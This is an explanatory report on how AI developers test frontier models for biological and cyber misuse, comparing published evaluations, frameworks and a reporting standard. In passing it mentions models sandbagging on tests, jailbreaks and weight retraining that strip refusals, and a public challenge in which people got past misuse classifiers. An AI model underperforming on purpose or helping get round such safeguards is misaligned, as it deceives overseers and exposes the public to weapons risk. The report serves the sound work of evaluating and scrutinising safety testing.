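# Testing Frontier AI Models for Biological and Cyber Misuse: Published Methods and Outside Testing

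## What misuse tests measure and what makes them credible

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Companies run these tests on their most capable models, called frontier models. The tests focus mostly on whether a model could be misused to make biological weapons or break into computer systems. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards against misuse. These safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and adding protections around it, such as filters and account checks.

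Nobody can test misuse directly, because that would mean giving the model to would-be attackers and seeing what happened. Every test is therefore a substitute, and much of the disagreement about results is over how good a substitute it is. The public learns of the results mainly from model reports, also called system cards or model cards, which companies publish alongside their models. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

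### One result from start to finish

Before anyone runs a new AI model to test whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon, the company works with specialists to write a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI model, for what, and which obstacle it would remove. In one example from *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, the obstacle is laboratory skill. A novice can read about a technique and still fail to carry it out in the lab.

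The next step is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the lower of two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. No test measures that directly, so the company picks tests of the obstacle, such as questions about experiments that went wrong, and has working scientists answer them too for comparison. It then tries to draw out the model's full ability through tools, time, prompting or extra training, which is called elicitation, and scores the results.

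If the model does as well as the scientists, the company knows that it can diagnose failed experiments on paper. To conclude that the model has reached the threshold, the company also has to assume that a novice would ask the right questions, understand the answers and carry them out by hand, and that nothing else, such as a lack of materials, would stop the attempt. If the model does much worse than the scientists, the company can argue that the obstacle remains. The Frontier Model Forum treats expert performance as a natural line for ruling out risk in this way, and says openly that this assumes novices who stay well below expert level do not pose enough risk to matter. A low score can therefore settle the question if the elicitation was good, but a high score mostly shows that the company needs either a harder test or more safeguards. The company can then keep testing, release the model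 behind stronger protections, or restrict who gets it.

Companies do not go through all of this for every model. The easiest method is to compare a new model with an older one that the company already considers safe. If the new model is weaker on every relevant benchmark, the company can stop there. This method works poorly near a threshold, where a small gain in score may come with a large gain in useful ability, and it does not work at all for a model that outperforms all earlier ones.

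### What each kind of test can show

The quickest test to run is a knowledge benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that a computer scores. The Virology Capabilities Test is the standard example in biology. Cai (2025), who works on biology tests at the research organisation SecureBio, described its design in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Each question describes a problem to fix in a virology laboratory, gives the necessary background, and asks which factors matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material, and that 172 of the full test's 279 questions require the model to interpret an image.

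Human experts got only 21.1% of the test's text-only questions right, even though they were virologists answering within their own narrow fields, so the questions are very hard. A model can therefore match the experts on these questions while getting nearly four in five wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was an early model to match the median virologist. By December 2025, when Cai spoke, models had passed human experts on many biology tests, and several of those tests were close to saturation, the point at which scores are so high that a test no longer distinguishes between models.

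Cai also said the test's main limit is that it covers a single exchange. A real novice would come back with follow-up questions and half-understood results. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test may also not be comparable across model reports, because developers can run different parts of it. The Beam developers ran only the text questions, fewer than half of the total, and they warn readers not to take their result as a score on the whole test.

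In a multi-step agent task, the model must use tools to get something done instead of answering a question. In SecureBio's ABC-Bench, models write the scripts or protocols for a biological task. According to Cai, models, "at least those that don't refuse", matched the median human expert here too, and SecureBio checked some of the protocols in a laboratory. The usual version in computer security is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver must break into a deliberately weak program to retrieve hidden text. Tasks like these are better evidence of usable skill than a quiz, but they take more work to build, and their results vary with the tools and time that the testers allow. Each one still isolates a single skill, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions that capture-the-flag exercises reproduce only limited aspects of real attacks.

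A cyber range goes further by simulating a computer network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack, from finding a way in to reaching a target. How much a success means depends on how difficult the network is to attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of that non-profit's comparison of companies' safety practices, records one system card with five range scenarios of "light-to-medium difficulty". A model that fails at that level is unlikely to be able to breach a well-defended company's network, but testers need a harder range to find out whether a model that succeeds could do so.

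In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model as they see fit, without fixed questions, and rate how much help it gives. They can follow up a strange answer, notice that a confident one is wrong, and find dangers that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. But their ratings are judgements that other specialists may not share, and a virologist knows better than a novice what to ask. The method also takes weeks of work by specialists, who are scarce.

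Uplift trials come closest to measuring what the thresholds describe. Uplift means how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as the internet. One group of novices gets the model and another does not, both attempt a harmless version of the steps an attacker would need, and the researchers compare success rates. The result therefore reflects how people use the model as well as what it can do. These trials are slow and demanding because researchers must recruit and supervise participants, and a trial with few participants can miss a real effect. Volunteers may also differ from attackers in motivation and persistence.

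The word "otherwise" in that definition doesn't specify a baseline. Google's framework measures uplift against a baseline with no generative AI, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. For its higher biological threshold, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline with only the best models of 2023. A company that used its competitors' current models as the baseline would almost always find little uplift, no matter how much help all the models gave.

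### Elicitation and the two ways of being wrong

A misuse test can produce a false negative, which clears a model that has the dangerous ability, or a false positive, which attributes the ability to a model that lacks it or could not use it to cause harm.

Weak elicitation is the most common cause of false negatives. Testers may give the model clumsy instructions, too few attempts or none of the tools an attacker would use. This happens even at companies that take testing seriously. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, in a note that remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The missing techniques included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and best-of-N, in which testers collect several answers and keep the best. Anthropic thought the risk of having substantially underestimated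 its models was low, but readers could not check this because the details were in an internal document.

The effort a test requires depends on the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match what the people in the threat model could realistically manage, and to leave a margin because users often discover better prompts and tools in the months after a release. A negative result therefore becomes less reliable over time. It can also be wrong from the start if the specialists picked the wrong obstacle, or if an attacker could combine two models that each fail the test alone. A model may also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers sandbagging in a separate part of its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

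False positives have their own causes. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, so that the score partly reflects memorised answers. The human baseline may be weak because the experts had no reference books, little time or no reason to try hard. Even if the test is sound, readers may overestimate the risk, because a benchmark leaves out every obstacle unrelated to knowledge, such as the need for restricted materials and specialised facilities.

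The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to lean towards extra testing when in doubt, because missing a danger does more harm than running an unnecessary test. These are reasonable grounds for testing further, but they less clearly justify restricting a model, because the same skill that helps attackers find flaws helps defenders find and fix them. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Forum therefore asks firms to weigh the benefits to defenders.

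### Testing with and without the safeguards

Refusals also cause false negatives, because a model that declines to answer a virology question gets no marks even if it could have answered correctly. Companies therefore measure ability with a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. The safeguarded product needs separate tests of whether its protections work.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, set out why a reader needs both results. The four possible combinations lead to different decisions:

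| | The product reliably refuses | The product often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **The helpful-only model lacks the ability** | Low risk, probably even if the company publishes the model's weights | Probably safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **The helpful-only model has the ability** | Possibly safe as a monitored online service; the company must protect the weights from theft | Unfit for any release until the safeguards improve |

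Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can remove its refusals. Attackers can also reach the underlying ability through a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, or through services that let customers retrain a model. Good refusal figures alone are therefore weak reassurance, because they cover only the attacks the testers tried and don't measure how much harm could follow if someone found another. A company that publishes only the helpful-only result shows how dangerous the model could be but not whether the protections work.

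As of early 2025, most companies had not published test results for their models both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found both in OpenAI's report on its o1 model. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version, without defining how often it still refused, and gave no figures for the safeguarded one. Google tested only the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5. Meta summed up its tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk for Llama 3.1 in one sentence that did not specify which version it had tested. Outside testers mostly had access only to the public product. Bowen and colleagues then ran both kinds of test on four models. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, their published summary, places GPT-4o in the worst category, with high dangerous capabilities and high compliance.

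### How three frameworks tie tests to decisions

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns novices and known kinds of weapon. The higher one concerns models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. For both, Anthropic plans classifier filters, access controls and security for the model's weights, with wider coverage at the higher level. The table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report in which it argues how much risk all its models pose given the safeguards. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

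Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is looser than it used to be. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first versions, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now also writes that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

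OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to the software vendor Future AGI's outline of version 2, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. After further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI found that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company announced stronger safeguards for the release.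 By then it was also rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Google sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) puts an alert threshold slightly below each one, to signal that a model may reach the critical level soon, possibly before the next scheduled assessment. Google also sets a lower "tracked" level for weapons, which Rijo summarizes as covering significant but not severe harm. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September Google withheld its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being.

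Under all of these policies, somebody has to judge whether a test score warrants action. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of the policies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, and phrases such as "as appropriate" left companies free to decide later. The study graded written commitments, and actual practice may be stricter or looser. Anthropic and Google have both revised their policies since, but "significantly help" is as open to interpretation in 2026 as it was before. Readers can assess the judgement behind a decision only if the company publishes its reasoning.

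### Four questions to ask of a published result

1. Does the company describe the test well enough for a reader to judge it? A bare statement that a model showed no meaningful uplift fails. A reader needs to know roughly what the tasks were, how many there were, who wrote and scored them, which version of the model took them and how people did on the same tasks. Companies have a fair reason to withhold some details, since a full description of a weapons test could itself help an attacker.

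2. Did the testers draw out the model's full ability? The signs to look for are a helpful-only model, tools and time that match the threat model, several attempts, and some check for sandbagging. This matters most when the result is reassuring.

3. Does the result support the conclusion? A company can run a good test and still claim too much or too little from it. It helps if the company stated beforehand which score would have changed its mind.

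4. Has someone independent checked, and could they say publicly what they found? An outside tester is a person or body not employed by the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) credits such work with confirming a company's claims, adding methods that the company did not choose, and supplying missing expertise. How much it adds depends on what the tester could see, and on the contract. When Anthropic commissions a full external review of a risk report, its policy lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of the company's conduct. A tester who needs the developer's approval to publish may still improve the developer's decision, but everyone else has only the developer's account of what the tester found.

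## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported in spring 2025

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new leading model between late March and late May 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. Each company tested its model for biological and cyber misuse and published the results. OpenAI and Google concluded that their models did not reach the dangerous level in either area. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion on cyber misuse, but it could no longer rule out that its model could seriously help someone with biological weapons, so it added safeguards.

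OpenAI published its system card for o3 with the model. The card is dated 16 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), the release date given in TechTarget's *OpenAI o3 and o4 explained*. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May (Perrigo, 2025, in *TIME*). Its system card, about 120 pages long, was public by 25 May, when Willison (2025) linked to it in *System Card*, a post on his blog.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without the safety report it had promised. At the White House in July 2023, it had committed to publishing one, with dangerous-capability tests included, for every major release that advanced the state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that there was still no report on 9 April. A spokesperson replied that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published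 the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, but on dangerous capabilities it contained only a note that a further report was "coming soon". The results appear in the version dated 9 May, about six weeks after the release. Google may well have had the results in time, but for several weeks people were using the model while nobody outside the company could examine the evidence.

### Biology at OpenAI and Google

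OpenAI tested o3 on four sets of biology questions. The human score was easiest to beat on a set of 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, each with one correct choice. Humans averaged 40%, and both o3 and the year-old GPT-4o did better. A set of 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols was harder. Nineteen scientists with doctorates scored a median of 42%, which only o3's helpful-only version with web access beat. No version reached the experts' consensus score of 54%.

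OpenAI also used a private test of know-how that people normally gain only by working in the field. On it, o3 scored above the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but below the expert consensus (80%). The remaining test consisted of long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The helpful-only model scored above 20% at every stage, which OpenAI described as approaching saturation, while the release version refused all operational planning questions.

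OpenAI concluded from this that o3 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, which it considered a limited risk because such experts already know a great deal. It wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help" novices. Its Safety Advisory Group therefore placed o3 below the High threshold, and the framework did not require a separate report on safeguards. OpenAI added a monitor for biological and chemical requests anyway. In a simulation on 309 unsafe conversations, which red-teamers had collected over about a thousand hours, the monitor missed four. The simulation did not include attackers who change tactics after the monitor blocks them.

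Google published less. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with multiple-choice questions and with open questions, whose answers specialists judged. Google found that the model gave accurate and detailed technical information but did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", and therefore placed it below the critical capability level. Google gave no human scores for comparison, so readers cannot tell whether the model did worse than an expert, or did better and Google still considered it safe. Outside testers also examined the model, but the model card covers only Google's own tests.

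### How Anthropic came to apply its ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was for models that could give novices significant help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had released all earlier Claude models under ASL-2.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) distinguishes rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from much harder rule-in tests, which can show that it is above. The most important biology test was a trial in which groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

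The control group averaged 25%, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the limit of acceptable risk and 5 times as the point where the added risk became significant. Opus 4 was below both thresholds, and every participant made critical errors, with or without Claude. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the result was too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out unacceptable risk.

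That was the right reading of such a small trial. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the Opus group's 63% would have put the multiple above 2.8, and Anthropic gave the uncertainty on both scores as 13 points either way. The upper line was five times the control score, which Ho and Berg (2025) noted would be 125% in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. Unless the rubric went above 100%, no model could have reached that line in this trial.

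Anthropic did not rely on the trial alone:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition-planning trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
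| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Red-teaming by Deloitte | No fixed line | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

Opus 4 crossed the rule-in line on one of the two long virology tasks but did badly on other evaluations. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models for three days and found critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. No model completed a test that involved the screening done by DNA-synthesis companies. Considering all the evidence, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and called the ASL-3 safeguards "a precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic was confident that the model did not need ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help state programmes.

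The decision on Sonnet 4 is harder to follow. Its scores on both virology tasks were above the rule-out line, in a middle range where Anthropic's own rules called for further evaluation. Anthropic kept it at ASL-2, mainly because it performed worse than Opus 4 and because Deloitte rated it about the same as the previous model. But a model can be clearly safer than Opus 4 and still be over the threshold, particularly when nobody knows whether Opus 4 itself is over it. The trial result for Sonnet 4 also came from an earlier version that Anthropic thought was probably weaker than the one it released.

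At Anthropic, one team wrote up the results, a separate team critiqued them, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The US and UK government institutes also tested Opus 4 before release, but the system card includes none of their findings. A few months later, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explained how the company interpreted the trial. The company accepted that a written plan leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, but argued that the result still made it plausible that a model could help a non-expert attacker more than the internet does.

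The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. Anthropic's redacted *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also lists monitoring after the fact, exemptions for vetted customers, and rewards of up to $26,000 for people who report a general way around the classifiers. In the system card's refusal tests, Opus 4 gave some harmful answers on biology without these protections. The protections blocked all of those answers when Anthropic reran the same prompts.

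### Hacking tests

All three companies relied mainly on capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI gave o3 twelve attempts at each of more than a hundred public challenges, and it solved 89% of those at high-school level, 68% at college level and 59% at professional level. OpenAI also built two cyber ranges, one imitating the network of a small online shop and one much simpler. o3 solved neither on its own or with a rough plan, and succeeded only when OpenAI gave it part of the solution code. OpenAI concluded that o3 was below High because it had not done well enough on the professional challenges and could not complete a range without that code.

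This part of the OpenAI report also has the best outside evidence. The security company Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, tested o3 on its own challenges, and the model solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs judged that o3 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The company has published its own account, so readers don't have to rely only on OpenAI's summary. OpenAI also gave the US and UK government institutes early access for biology and cyber tests, but reported no results from either.

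On Google's main suite of attack tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. These results reached the alert threshold for one of Google's two critical cyber levels, but not the level itself. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. Based on its tests of Gemini 2.0, it had expected the 2.5 generation to stay below the critical levels, which it did. Of the three companies, Google most clearly linked a cyber score to an action, but it did not publish the score that triggers the alert.

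Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking. Opus 4 solved 12 of 15 web challenges, 8 of 22 cryptography challenges, and 2 of 4 challenges that involved attacking several machines on a network, with up to 30 attempts per challenge. No earlier Claude model had solved a network challenge unaided. Anthropic also tested Opus 4 on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, with help from attack software built at Carnegie Mellon University. Anthropic concluded that its models did not have "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain".

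### The missing step between score and conclusion

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that these reports mostly failed to support their conclusions. The companies published scores that often looked strong, then declared the models safe enough without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion or what score would have changed it.

One example was o3's biology results. AI Lab Watch said that o3 had scored near the maximum on one of the four tests and matched or beat experts on the rest, which if anything suggested that the model was dangerous. This slightly overstates the results, since o3 fell short of the expert consensus on two tests, and most versions of it were below the median expert on laboratory protocols. OpenAI could also reasonably argue that the High threshold is about helping a novice produce a real threat, and that a model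 can answer questions better than a virologist without helping a novice that much. But if beating the experts on all four tests would not have shown that o3 had reached High, it is hard to see how the same tests showed that it was close. OpenAI must have had some idea of where the threshold was to call a model "on the cusp", but it did not publish it.

On hacking, AI Lab Watch pointed to Anthropic's simulated networks. Anthropic names these and the smaller network challenges as its key indicators of catastrophic risk, but the only result it published for the simulated networks is that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on two of them, so Opus 4 must have done well on one of the tests that mattered most, and Anthropic did not explain why this was acceptable. The best defence is that Opus 4 had help from the Carnegie Mellon software.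 Without it, Opus 4 solved one of three medium network challenges and none of the hard web challenges. That supports Anthropic's conclusion to some extent, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left out the success rates on the simulated networks, which would be of little use to an attacker.

The website's other complaint was weak elicitation. In its most striking example, Google's reported score on a test of AI research skill rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when Google counted several attempts instead of one. Such choices can affect scores more than a new model does, and readers can rarely see them. OpenAI acknowledged the general problem and described its results as a lower bound on what o3 could do.

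The strongest general defence of these omissions is that some details are too sensitive to publish. Anthropic withheld some biology thresholds and results for this reason, but gave its complete assessment to its outside red-teamers and pre-release testers. It also promised the two government institutes a minimally redacted version of its capabilities report. The reasoning that AI Lab Watch could not find may therefore exist, and qualified people may have read it. This offers some reassurance about Anthropic's decision, though the public still has to take it on trust. Secrecy also does not explain every gap. Ho and Berg cite the missing maximum score for the acquisition trial, which readers need to interpret the result and which would not help an attacker.

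### Saturation, and the developers that published no results

Ho and Berg looked at biology testing by eight developers. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's ten tests, 50% of OpenAI's four and 80% of Google's five. The numbers of tests are small, but the percentages show where each company put its effort. Only Anthropic reported a trial with human participants for its current models. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025), which compares seven developers, also lists no such trial by any other developer.

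In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on public biology benchmarks. By mid-2025, most of those benchmarks were close to saturation. The Virology Capabilities Test was the exception, and Ho and Berg think Anthropic was mistaken to call it saturated. Opus 4 had passed the expert average of 22.1%, so the test could no longer be used to rule out risk. But the best score by any model was o3's 43.8%, so the test could still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

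A low benchmark score is reassuring, but a high one doesn't show whether a lack of laboratory skill, equipment or materials would still stop an attacker. Benchmarks therefore stop giving a clear answer as models improve and their scores rise. A benchmark can also seem relevant but miss what makes an attack difficult. One popular benchmark asks models to find errors planted in published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

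Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not strongly show that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests could not rule out that possibility either. These positions are compatible if the company must show that its model is safe, which is how Anthropic used its thresholds.

Meta said that it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber risks, and Amazon said that it had done some red-teaming of its Nova models, but neither published results. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk, except for a draft in which xAI mentioned four tests it had considered.

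Meta later published much more in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a fairly small coding model and gives full scores for it and three other models whose weights anyone can download. One of them is Llama 4 Maverick, so biology and cyber scores for that model became available about a year after Meta released it. Maverick scored above the human expert baseline on all three SecureBio tests in the report, but the gap was larger than the margin of error only in molecular biology. In cybersecurity, it solved 7 of 40 public challenges. None of the four models fully broke into any of ten practice machines.

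Meta justified releasing Code World Model on the grounds that it performed no better overall than existing open models. This is a fair argument about the effect of one release, since nobody can recall weights that are already public. But any comparison with competitors' current models would justify releasing a model that only matches them. Meta also did not retrain the model to bring out harmful abilities, a test that matters particularly for open weights, because it assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in training language models. It lists this among the work's limitations and intends to try such retraining in future.

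### From absent ability to working safeguards

The argument over whether biology scores showed that a model was safe soon mattered less, because the companies stopped making that claim. About three months after the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were all saying that their strongest models might give extremists substantial help with biological weapons. The case for releasing these models now depended on filters to block that help and security to prevent theft of the weights.

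The companies also differed in how much evidence they gave about their safeguards. According to the website AI Lab Watch, Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable plans for their filters and decent evidence that the filters worked. Google's report contained almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were. AI Lab Watch also described the companies' security claims as either doubtful or promising too little protection to keep out criminal hackers. Google has since moved its full results and safeguard plans into separate safety reports, which Google DeepMind lists on its website.

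Anthropic's evidence for the ASL-3 classifiers is among the more detailed. In a public challenge, participants tried to get a model protected by earlier classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four managed all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Their answers usually contained less detail than an unprotected model would have given. The classifiers deployed with Opus 4 were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests by mistake, and Anthropic warned that they might be easier to get around.

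## A standard for reporting biology tests, and the reasons to withhold detail

When critics complained about the model reports of spring 2025, there was no agreed list of what such a report should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one that August in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", and the first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Companies can use the standard as a checklist while writing a report, and outsiders can use it to grade the result.

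Eight people wrote the standard. Seven work at GovAI, METR, SecureBio or Stanford University, and one is independent. They built on an earlier checklist by one of them, Luca Righetti of GovAI, and revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They wanted safety teams to be able to meet the standard with little work beyond running the test properly. Many of the sample answers they wrote took only a few sentences.

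### What a report has to contain

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What the report has to state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The attacker, the kind of misuse and the ability that the test concerns; what a high or low score would show; one sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
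| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods for drawing out its ability |
| Performance | Average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How many people took the test, who they were and how they scored; or why there is no human comparison, and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have changed it, expected progress in the near future, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreement |

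A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. One criterion covers how to interpret a score. For half a point, the company must say whether a score on this test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. For the full point, it must also give the range of scores that would count as such evidence, justify the range, and say whether it chose the range before or after running the test. In a sample answer about an imaginary model, the company had registered in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model could not troubleshoot at an expert level. A higher score would only mean that the company had to test further.

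Only information inside the model report counts. A company that runs a public benchmark but leaves out the human scores loses the credit, even though anyone can find those scores in the benchmark's original paper. The rule matters because few readers will look them up, and a model's score can mislead without the human comparison.

The standard lets a company leave out sensitive details without penalty on two conditions. The company must say in its report that it gave the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party must vouch for the point in question.

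STREAM grades only the reporting of a test. A company could run a weak test, describe it perfectly and score full marks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. A good grade means that outsiders have enough information to find the test's weaknesses themselves.

### How the spring 2025 reports measured up

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti graded the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard all three researchers had helped write. For Gemini, they used a version of the model card dated 27 June, later than the one that first included the results. The three reports came out before STREAM, so the grades show what companies usually published and don't imply that any company broke a rule.

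For most tests, two of the three researchers separately graded the reporting and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle differences, usually by consensus and occasionally by vote. Only one researcher initially graded Google's report, because time was short. The researchers also sent their grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the grades.

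Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and for automated grading, so the study counted 23. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight were met fully. No single test met that many. OpenAI's test on laboratory protocols met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and its long-answer questions about biological threats met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19.

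The reporting gaps differed among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. For the virology tests, Google alone gave labelled confidence intervals but left out human scores, which the other two gave. Anthropic published a threshold for individual benchmarks. OpenAI explained clearly how it turned a multiple-choice test on protocols into an open-ended one. A company could therefore close many of its gaps by adopting its rivals' reporting practices, or by copying the number of questions and the human scores from a benchmark's original paper.

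All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of them: a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

Google's model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its chart of six tests showed a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores to the chart, it showed that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison favors Gemini on the virology test, because the experts had to pick out every correct answer and the model only one. Google may still have been right that the model was below its critical level, but readers of the card could not see how well the model had done compared with experts.

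The answer format caused a similar problem for OpenAI. On the version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, which SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Anyone who relied on the 59% scores would have missed a real gain in ability. OpenAI can't be blamed for departing from SecureBio's recommendation, which had not yet been published.

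Anthropic kept its weapons knowledge questions private and gave no example, so a reader can't tell whether they require recalling facts or planning. That makes it impossible to judge how worrying it would have been if Opus 4 had reached the threshold of 27 out of 33. Publishing one question with the dangerous words blacked out would have helped a good deal.

These grades cover only benchmarks, so they exclude Anthropic's acquisition-planning trial and all expert red-teaming. Reed and colleagues accept that others might grade some items differently, and they have the impression that model reports have become more detailed over time.

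### Reasons to hold details back

One reason to keep test questions secret is that published questions can end up in the training data of later models. This risk justifies keeping a question set private, but not withholding the number of questions. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single example carries much less of this risk than publishing the whole set.

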